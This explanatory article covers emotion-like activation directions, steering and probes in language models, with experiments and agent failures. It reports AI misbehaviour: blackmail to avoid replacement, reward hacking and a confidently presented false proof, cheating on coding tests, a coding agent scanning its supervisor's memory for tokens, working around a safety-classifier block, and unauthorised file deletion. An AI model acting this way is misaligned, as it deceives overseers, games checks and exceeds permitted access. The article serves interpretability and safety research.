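# Transient internal states that change how language models behave

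## What a transient internal state is and why a rare one matters

A language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. What it writes depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed while people use the model. It also depends on the context, which is all the text the model is currently processing, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of any actions the model has taken. As the model processes the context, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. A transient internal state is a pattern of activations that the current context produces and that ends with that context, unless something carries it over, such as notes that the model rereads in its next session.

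Some of these states change how a model behaves. Researchers have studied patterns that resemble desperation, patterns that accompany a model's drift from its usual role as a helpful assistant, and patterns that a particular cue switches on. These states matter for AI safety because a model with fixed weights can behave well in nearly every context and badly in a few, and a developer who tests it on ordinary prompts may never see the bad behaviour.

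### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer L it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far:

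x_L = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens by reading from one token's residual stream and writing into another's. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Because the draw is random, the same context can lead to different behaviour on different runs.

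Here, an activation is the set of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes to it stays there until a later layer deletes it.

### A concept as a direction

Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in this space. Researchers usually find one by running the model on passages that express the concept and on matched passages that do not, averaging the activations in each group, and subtracting the second average from the first. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) for passages expressing calm and (1, −2) for the matched passages. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

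To see how far a new activation h = (3, 1) points along d, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. This is the dot product, and for a direction of length 1 it equals the projection:

h · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

The average calm passage projects to 4.0 and the average matched passage to −1.0, so 2.6 is closer to the calm average. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the same calculation to a real model, using activations at layer 20 averaged over the tokens of a response.

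Raw averages also pick up features unrelated to the concept, such as the general style of the passages. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) deal with this by finding the main directions along which neutral stories vary, then subtracting from each emotion vector its projection onto them. In the toy case, removing the calm component from h gives h − 2.6d = (1.44, −1.08), whose projection onto d is zero.

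A probe is a simple classifier, or a projection like the one above, that reads a concept from activations. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction in the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Adding 2d to h gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6.

Both tools need someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and people work out its meaning afterwards from the texts that activate it.

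An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one together with a second model that tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that contain the information needed to do this. The descriptions still include invented details, but their general themes are more reliable, and a claim that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true.

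### How a state lasts when the weights do not change

A language model can stay in a state from one token to the next even though its weights don't change, and attention is one way it does so. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token, and the model keeps these in memory. When a later token arrives, the layer compares that token's query vector with the stored keys. The better a key matches, the more its value contributes to the new token's residual stream. What the model computed at an early token therefore stays available to every later one.

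Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, show that a single edit to this memory can change the style of a whole answer. They ran prompts through small models, altered the stored keys and values once at a single token position, and let the models continue writing with their weights frozen. The models shifted towards spelling out their reasoning step by step, and the shift lasted throughout their answers. The effect on accuracy was uneven. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on arithmetic word problems. States that ordinary text produces also last a while. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, fitted probes to Qwen3 and LLaMA models and could still detect the emotional tone of a text's opening hundreds of tokens later.

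The other way a transient state can affect later behavior is through the text, because a model rereads what it has written. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them on each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running sum. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect on harder problems. Across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks, failed attempts left in the context lowered performance by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure.

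The two papers disagree about whether earlier mistakes affect models that reason at length before answering. Sinha and colleagues found no effect, while Cheng and colleagues consider the problem persistent in current reasoning models. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can easily recompute a running sum from scratch, but after a failed attempt at a hard problem, it may follow the same approach.

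To attribute an effect to a model's activations, researchers have to rule out the words as the cause. Ferrara (2026) controls for this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. He added a direction associated with pain to the activations of open models while they answered neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. In one condition, the model processed the transcript with the direction applied again. In the other, it processed the same transcript, including the altered words, without any added direction. Any difference between the two sets of reports must come from the activations. The reports hardly differed in the three smaller configurations, where the models picked the same category in at least 98.7% of paired trials across all the directions he tested.

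### Context, weights and triggers

When a model behaves unexpectedly, people often say it "has become" deceptive or hostile. That description doesn't specify whether anything about the model changed or only its input. It helps to distinguish three cases.

Context alone can produce a transient internal state. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. Its accuracy on general factual questions dropped from 99% to 11.8%. The weights did not change, and the model answered correctly when the context was empty.

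Someone can also change a model's weights. One test case in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt, and the learned behavior persists in a new conversation.

A trained-in trigger is a link that training builds into the weights and that does nothing until a context contains the right cue. Such links can form by accident. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their verbalizer to five such transcripts, its descriptions repeatedly referred to the foreign language long before the model wrote any of it, as though the user were secretly a native speaker. The prompt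 in the Russian case mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language.

Starting a fresh conversation ends a state that the context alone produced, but it does not undo a change to the weights. If a trained-in trigger caused the state, a fresh conversation ends the current episode, but the next context containing the cue starts another.

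### How a rare state adds up

The overall rate of a behaviour is a sum over contexts:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(context) × P(behaviour given context)

The left-hand side expresses the model's disposition to behave that way over a stated range of contexts. The last factor on the right is the chance that one answer to a particular query shows the behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability and bases its forecasts of deployment risk on it.

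Suppose one context in 100,000 produces a particular internal state, and the model misbehaves half the time in that state and never otherwise. Call the contexts that produce this state trigger contexts. The overall rate of misbehavior is 0.00001 × 0.5, or five in a million.

A developer tests the model on 10,000 prompts drawn from the same mix that users send. The chance that none of them is a trigger context is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90.5%, so the state has about a 9.5% chance of occurring during the test. Because the model may behave well even in that state, the chance that the test finds any misbehaviour is about 4.9%, and roughly 19 out of 20 such tests find none. The developer would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including even one trigger context.

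Once deployed, the model encounters about 100 trigger contexts in ten million queries and misbehaves about 50 times. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. At one billion queries a day, the model in this example would misbehave about 5,000 times daily.

A rate of five in a million can also come from a model that misbehaves with that same probability in every context. The 10,000-prompt test could barely distinguish this model from one whose risk is concentrated in a rare state, but the difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. If the risk is concentrated in a state, finding a single trigger context is enough to reproduce the behaviour, because the model will misbehave in about five of every ten runs on it. The state may also be visible in the activations, and researchers can look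 for what the trigger contexts have in common. If the risk is spread evenly, there is no state or trigger context to find.

The calculation counts one chance to misbehave per context, so it underestimates the risk from a model that works as an agent and takes many actions in a row. If the state lasts for five actions and the model has an independent 50% chance of misbehaving on each, it misbehaves at least once in 97% of the contexts that produce the state. The calculation also holds only if test prompts resemble real use. A state that appears only after hours of failed attempts will never appear in a test made of short questions, however many the developer runs.

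### Evidence for a state

Suppose someone claims that a model deleted a file because its context had put it into a state resembling desperation. The claim would gain support if researchers could detect the state in the model's activations before the deletion, if altering the state changed what the model did, and if the state subsided when the context changed.

Reading a state is the easiest part of studying it and proves little by itself. Van der Ben and colleagues found, in two open models, an axis that tracks human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. They ran no steering test, so we don't know whether the models use this information. The same reading can also mean different things in different contexts. In the opposite-day experiment, a probe that Lampinen and colleagues had fitted in an empty context ended up classifying false answers as "factual".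 *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the persona, or character, it is enacting. A probe built on the default assistant may therefore become less accurate when the model moves away from that character.

Asking a model about its internal state cannot replace measuring that state with a probe. In Ferrara's experiments, Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials, although a probe distinguished pain from sadness almost perfectly. The pain direction still affected the model's choices. When the model could either delete a user's photographs or switch on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and 16–29% under a sadness direction.

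When an internal state occurs can change how researchers interpret it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Their verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

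A state that comes before a behaviour may still not cause it, because something earlier in the context can cause both. Interventions therefore give the strongest evidence. The same researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while revealing in the developer's instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description of a single token, turned the edit into a direction, and steered with it at that token. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random direction.

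This kind of control is necessary because any strong injection disturbs a model. Ferrara goes further and rescales his random directions until they disrupt the model's predictions as much as the pain direction does, to within 3%. Even a well-controlled injection shows only that a state can produce a behaviour. To show that the state caused the behaviour in a particular case, researchers have to remove the state from a context where it arose by itself and see the behaviour stop.

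A transient state differs from a change to the weights in that it subsides. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and the factuality reading swung back and forth as the model played each part. The swings are good evidence that the pattern is temporary, but weak evidence that it affects the model's behaviour, because the readings were taken after the answer was already in the text. There is a simpler test for a behaviour that someone has already observed, which is to delete the suspect passage and rerun the rest many times. If the behaviour continues at the same rate, its cause is in the weights or the remaining context.

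## Emotion-like directions and what steering along them does

Much of the research on transient states concerns emotion-related patterns, and most of that work stems from one study. In April 2026 a team at Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a direction in its activations for each of 171 emotion concepts, and that steering along some of them changes its behavior. One test put the model in a simulated company where it could blackmail someone. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), strengthening the "desperate" direction while suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way cut it to zero.

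Claude's weights are not public, and the team released neither its code nor its texts, so other researchers have rebuilt the method from its description and applied it to open models. They find emotion directions in nearly all of these models. The effects of steering vary far more, between models and between tasks, and without careful controls, researchers can easily mistake damage to the model for a change in its behaviour.

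### How researchers extract an emotion direction

Van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zurich replicated the method on a small scale with Apertus-8B, whose training data and code are public, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They first prompted each model to write nine short stories for each of the 171 emotions, 1,539 in all, plus 40 neutral ones. The emotion stories had to convey a character's feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances, without using the word for the emotion or its direct synonyms. Otherwise, the resulting direction might only detect the word.

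The researchers then ran the stories through each model and recorded the residual stream at nearly every layer. Averaging over all the tokens in an emotion's nine stories gave one raw vector per layer, u_e, where e stands for the emotion. To strip out what all stories have in common, they averaged the activations of each neutral story and computed the principal components of the 40 averages, which are the directions, at right angles to one another, along which the averages vary most. They kept just enough components, p_1 to p_K, to account for half of the variation, and subtracted the raw vector's projection onto each:

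v_e = u_e − Σ (u_e · p_k) p_k, summed over k = 1 to K

What remains, v_e, is the emotion direction at that layer.

The clean-up can have a large effect. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, applied a similar step to two small Qwen2.5 models and found that a single component accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text at the layers they used. They also measured the cosine similarity between the difference between positive and negative emotions and a direction that separates positive from negative tweets. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the larger model, it rose from 0.17 to 0.66 after the clean-up.

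### What the directions look like across models

Van der Ben and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 emotion directions to see how the directions relate to each other. The first component is the pleasantness axis mentioned earlier, which psychologists call valence. Its peak correlations with human ratings, 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, are close to the 0.81 reported for Claude.

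The two models reach these peaks at opposite ends of the network. On the stories Gemma wrote, the correlation in Apertus is only 0.13 at layer 19, then jumps to 0.72 by layer 22 and stays high. In Gemma it peaks at layer 16 and drops to 0.14 one layer later. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changes at that point, so the model probably still has the information, but the component that carried it no longer does. A direction taken from one layer may therefore be of little use at another.

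Arousal, or how activated or agitated an emotion is, replicates much less well. In Claude, the second component reportedly correlates with arousal at 0.66. In both open models, the correlation was about 0.2 on stories written by Apertus and above 0.4 on stories written by Gemma. Since even Apertus had a higher correlation on Gemma's stories than on its own, the difference seems to come from the stories and not from whether the model wrote them.

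A much larger replication suggests that results for arousal also differ because they depend on the layer and the set of emotions tested. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 stories and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. The correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but the arousal result held only in later layers and with the full set of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

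Hollowell also found that the vectors the model assigns to tokens, before any layer has processed them, already correlate with valence at 0.48, though with arousal at only 0.18. So part of the map comes from the vocabulary, and a good match with human ratings is poor evidence that a model is in any particular state. Like the ETH team, Hollowell did not test steering.

### Why raw steering effects cannot be compared

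Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3.2 (3 billion). Jeong scaled each push to a fixed fraction of the length of the model's activations. In all nine models, the projection onto the target emotion moved in the expected direction. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in the text in 37 of 40 scenarios.

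The sizes of these movements differed enormously between models. Steering towards "happy" raised the projection by 16 in the base version of Llama-3.2 and by 7,591 in the base version of Gemma-3-1B. Jeong traces much of the gap to the shape of the activation space, so it does not show that Gemma represents happiness hundreds of times more strongly. When the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 read 20 unrelated factual sentences, its activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.988, meaning nearly all pointed the same way. The figure for Llama-3.2 was 0.686. When activations fill such a narrow cone, a small push can change the projection a lot. Activation length may also contribute, since a push set as a fraction of that length is larger in absolute terms when activations are longer. Jeong tried to correct for the narrow cone by dividing each effect by one minus the average similarity, but this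 widened the gap.

A larger change in projection also doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour. Llama's projection moved least, but its text became the most incoherent. Jeong tracked this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. From the weakest steering to the strongest, perplexity rose 125-fold in the base version of Llama and only 1.7-fold in GPT-2. In Gemma-3 it fell, because the model repeated single words such as "contentment", and repetition is easy to predict. Broken text can therefore score as fluent on an automatic measure, so somebody has to read the outputs.

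### The blackmail study of Gemma 3 12B

A case study of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, measured blackmail and also graded coherence. The model plays an AI assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Given the same prompt each time, it sometimes uses the affair for blackmail and sometimes writes only honest emails. The experimenter built a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation with opposite feelings, and added it at layer 16 of 48.

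| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. With 15, blackmail rates of 13%, 67% and 80% correspond to 2, 10 and 12 runs. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 2 and 10 less than 1% of the time, so mild calm steering very probably reduced blackmail. The increase under desperate steering, from 10 runs to 12, could easily be due to chance.

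The last two rows show why coherence needs its own column. Strong steering towards desperation left only 7% of the outputs readable, and because a model that writes nonsense cannot blackmail anyone, the blackmail rate alone would make this steering look like a perfect safety measure. Steering towards negative emotions may be especially likely to make text incoherent. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that steering towards joy kept a model's text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Three raters who did not know which text was which agreed on the change in tone.

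Steering along each of the four random directions destroyed the model's writing, so their blackmail rate of zero is uninformative. At strength 2, random steering left no readable outputs, while calm steering left 73% of outputs coherent and still eliminated blackmail. This difference in coherence makes generic disruption an unlikely explanation for the calm result.

The study has no random-push control at strength 1, where its result is cleanest. A mild random push might also reduce blackmail and leave the text intact. Random directions are also a rather easy comparison. Ordinary text varies between calm and desperate all the time, but it probably never moves activations along an arbitrary line, so a model may tolerate a push along any meaningful direction better than a random one. A direction for an unrelated concept would be a stricter test.

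Khan and colleagues showed how much such controls can matter by comparing their emotion directions with 50 random ones of equal length. They measured how far each direction moved a model's preference for labelling a text positive over negative. Before they removed the component found in neutral text, the valence direction had an effect, but at every strength, in both models and on both datasets, at least one random direction had a larger one. After they removed it, the valence direction had a larger effect than all 50 random ones. A researcher who skipped this step and tested only one or two random directions could have called the original valence direction a success.

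### A decision that can be read but not steered

In the blackmail study, the experimenter also looked for a direction that represents the choice itself, training a probe at each layer to distinguish 83 runs that ended in blackmail from a matched set in which the model held back. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen blackmail run higher than a randomly chosen restrained run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

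At the point where the model first writes in its reasoning that the affair gives it leverage, the probe did not beat chance at any layer after correction for testing many layers. By the end of the reasoning, just before the model acts, the probe's AUROC reached about 0.74, meaning it ranked a positive example above a negative one about three times in four.

Steering with the decision direction had almost no effect. Subtracting it at three different layers lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise. The experimenter then tried ablation, which removes a direction from the activations, and applied it at every layer. Blackmail fell to zero, but the output was incoherent. All fifteen runs repeated the same few junk tokens until they hit the length limit. Ablating random directions also broke the model in three cases out of five, so the collapse is not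 evidence of anything specific to the decision direction.

One explanation is that the probe detects which way the text already leans by the end of the reasoning, and the direction it finds need not have caused that lean. But only the desperate direction changes behaviour, even though its cosine similarity with the decision direction is about 0.75. The experimenter used different layers and scales for the two, and either could explain the difference, as could the emotional part of the desperate direction. At this similarity, a desperate vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.66 perpendicular to the decision direction, which is large enough to be a separate cause. The experimenter is about 80% confident that the steering effect is real and only about 50% confident that emotion explains it.

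Ablation results can mislead even when the text stays readable. When Khan and colleagues removed the whole space spanned by their uncleaned emotion directions from the larger Qwen model, its accuracy at classifying tweets fell by 9.67 points. Removing a random space with the same number of dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.46 points. But emotion directions lie where the activations are large, so removing them changed the activations over twenty times as much as removing the random space did. When the researchers matched the size of the change, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 1.10 points more than removing the random one. On film reviews the extra loss was about half that, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

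### Weak, null and reversed results

*Gemotions*, the closest thing to a larger repeat of the blackmail experiment, found very little effect from steering. It tested a compressed 4-bit version of Gemma4-31B, using directions extracted from 171,000 stories. With 100 runs per condition, the model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 82% with calm added, 89% with desperate added and 91% with calm subtracted. The rates fall in the predicted order, but no steered condition differs from the baseline by more than chance would readily produce. The high baseline left little room for an increase, but adding calm barely lowered the rate even though there was plenty of room for a decrease. The steering may have been too weak.

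In another replication, most of the effects had the wrong sign. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between pairs of activities, converted the choices into chess-style ratings, and then steered the model with 35 emotions while it read about half of the activities. Positive emotions should raise the ratings and negative ones lower them, but only 3 of the 35 did as expected. The effects were also tiny. Steering with "content" changed the average rating by −4.6 points, whereas "blissful" had reportedly changed Claude's by +212.

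Hong attributes the reversal to safety training, which would make Llama rate unsafe activities much lower when steered toward a positive emotion. But in an earlier, smaller run on the same model, with the same safety training, all ten emotions tested had the expected sign. The two runs used different sets of stories and emotions, so the way the directions were extracted is at least as likely a cause.

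A direction that reliably changes behaviour may still help on one task and hurt on another. *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a test in which Gemma-2-2B has failed a coding problem seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. Steering towards "calm and confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44% when the model could cheat by using a setting that fakes a passing result, but lowered it from 46% to 8% when the model could cheat by copying a stored answer. This is weak evidence, since two AI judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and the forum LessWrong rejected the post under its ban on text written by language models. But it fits with *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), which had small models play games involving trust, sharing and punishment. Steering towards happiness tended to make them more cooperative and steering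 towards anger less so, but the effects depended heavily on the model and the game, and some were the opposite of what one would expect from people.

### Words or hidden state

Steering can change a model's behaviour without putting it into anything like a lasting state. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models along axes for valence and arousal. In one test, they measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. On political questions, Llama sided with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% when steered toward lower arousal and 84% when steered toward higher arousal. Steering along nine random directions barely changed the rate. Steering along the valence axis had less regular effects, and on one set of questions it reduced sycophancy in both directions.

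Sun and colleagues propose that steering works by changing the model's word choice, an explanation they call lexical mediation. Words such as "sure" and "sorry" lie at different points on the emotional axes, so steering along an axis makes some of them more likely, and the model then continues from the word it has written. The evidence comes from how often models refuse requests, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that steering works only through word choice. The Qwen3 models needed about seven times as much steering as Llama for a comparable effect.

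In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment in which vocabulary cannot explain the model's choice. An unsteered model visits two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each, and writes a few sentences about its experience each time. The researchers then feed the finished text back through the model and add a positive or negative direction only while it processes the visits to one zone. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in. The words are identical in every condition, and only the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens differ.

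In OLMo-2-32B, an open model, more positive directions shifted the choice further towards the steered zone, and a negative direction shifted it away. Berg and Kaiser tested seven models and found a robust effect in five, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. They included most of the controls that the blackmail study lacks. They capped the steering strength at a level where each model still wrote coherently, compared the valence direction with 24 random ones, and built further directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. In the five models, the directions for these unrelated concepts had smaller effects at the same strength. Choosing a zone is much less serious than blackmail, but the experiment shows that a state can outlast the steering that created it and affect a later choice without leaving a trace in the text.

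The developers of OLMo also published versions of the model from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could see when the effect appears. It was nearly absent in the base model and grew mainly during preference optimisation, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction hardly changed over the same period. A model can therefore have the direction long before its choices depend on it. This may partly explain why so many replications find the emotion map while steering results differ.

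In a final experiment, OLMo wasn't told what the steering did but could remove it by calling a tool named "reset". It called the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 7% under random steering and 4–5% under positive steering. Sometimes it wrote that it had no personal experiences while calling the tool. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than it did when unsteered.

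### What an emotion direction represents

Berg and Kaiser have evidence against treating a high value on the "desperate" direction as a measure of the model's own state. They rewrote their transcripts so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered while the model processed her visits. In the three models they tested, this moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. It also moved the model's prediction for a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone. The valence seems to attach to the place, regardless of who visited it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) uses emotion readings from Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to propose a test of whether such directions track emotions or situations.

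None of these results imply that a model feels anything. The extraction method finds what a model's activations have in common when it processes stories about desperate characters, and a system can represent a character's despair without sharing it. Anthropic's team uses "functional emotions" to mean patterns that influence behaviour as an emotion would. Goldenberg and Gross point out that this is not a claim that Claude feels emotions, and they question whether the patterns do for a model what emotions do for people. Berg and Kaiser, whose experiments come closest to the tests biologists use on animals, say that their data neither establish that models have experiences nor rule it out.

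## Internal states recorded during real agent failures

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put a state into a model and observed what followed. To learn whether such states also arise on their own when a model gets into trouble, researchers have to record its activations while it works. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, contains a detailed record of this kind. Anthropic let only selected partners use the model because it was so skilled at breaking into software.

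The researchers applied emotion directions, SAE features and an activation verbalizer to failures from training and from staff sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They selected notable cases of misbehaviour from early versions of the model, so the episodes show that a state can accompany a failure, but not how often it does.

### Repeated failure and the "desperate" signal

When Mythos Preview repeatedly fails at a task, its activations move along the "desperate" and "frustrated" directions, often while its reasoning loops. In some cases this happened before reward hacking, which means passing a task's check without achieving the task's purpose. Anthropic describes two episodes in detail.

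In the first case, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved as stated. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but attempted a proof anyway. The "desperate" reading climbed and stayed high while the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck", announced that it was giving up, and kept trying. The reading dropped when the model settled on a trivial special case, with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked this shortcut 56 times, and the reading spiked again when the model briefly doubted that the shortcut would work. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model presented its incorrect final proof with confidence.

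In the second case, the model had to answer a simple question, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. "Frustrated" peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed silently. "Desperate" rose more slowly over 847 attempts, as the model tried to extract the output through file names, network ports and DNS queries, which look up the addresses of web names. It labelled one piece of its code a "desperate hack". Near the end, "sorry" rose while the model drafted and redrafted an apology for having no answer.

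In both episodes the readings follow the model's progress closely. But each point on the curves averages 500 tokens in the first episode and 2,000 in the second, so the curves don't show whether "desperate" fell just before or just after the model chose its shortcut. The model was also writing about being stuck and desperate. Since the direction comes from stories about desperate characters, some of the signal may simply reflect those words. Anthropic reports no steering on either episode, so there is no direct evidence that a lower "desperate" reading would have kept the model from taking the shortcut.

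### Answer thrashing

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. The model writes a word other than the intended one, acknowledges the mistake, and repeats it when trying again, while expressing anger or distress. It usually recovers, but occasionally it stops trying and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in those of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

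The researchers averaged the model's activations over 40 examples. Activations for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high through the loop and returned to baseline when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern. Anthropic had already examined emotion-related features during thrashing in Opus 4.6.

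Thrashing is good evidence that such a state is temporary, because the readings return to normal within a single response. The negative signals jump at the first error, so they probably do not cause it. Anthropic once blamed wrongly labelled answers in the training data, but it has since seen thrashing on variable names in code and now suspects that the model has memorised certain sequences. If so, the error comes from the weights and puts the unwanted word in the context, which then produces the state. The state might still prolong the loop, but testing that would require steering during the loop, and the card reports no such experiment.

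An accident with a later model supports the view that failure causes the distress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It describes early prototypes of a safeguard that altered the model's abilities while it was running. The prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the affected copies showed apparent distress similar to that seen in thrashing. Anthropic then tracked distress using both internal probes and outward signs, and the version it launched caused no increase in distress.

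The unprovable inequality and the broken tool are unusual causes of distress, at least in a more recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) attributes only around 1% of the distress expressed in training to broken or impossible tasks. The rest occurred on tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify. Responses were three to five times as likely to express distress when the model was very uncertain and kept reversing its answer. These figures come from grading the model's text, so they exclude states that don't show up in the text.

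### Aggressive and destructive actions

Some failures in the Mythos Preview card don't look like despair. In one Claude Code session, a user wanted the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that the model had managed to sign before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the source code of the credential-handling system, and finally tried to extract tokens from the live memory of the process supervising it.

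An SAE feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected running processes and grew stronger during the memory scan. A feature for persisting after failure was active after each error, and one that responds to words like "jackpot" grew stronger as the model had partial successes. Anthropic speculates that the drive to reach the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The feature activations suggest that the model represented both, but they do not show how one outweighed the other.

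A second session shows that a feature's label can mislead. A safety classifier, a program that screens the model's actions, stopped it from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned a script that would let the user add the flag at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as registering that the model is getting round a check, not that it regards doing so as wrong. The classifier caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a script without it.

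Destructive actions are rare, so to study what makes them more or less likely, the researchers collected real Claude Code sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database while answering a diagnostic question. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had the model write new continuations from that point, with and without steering.

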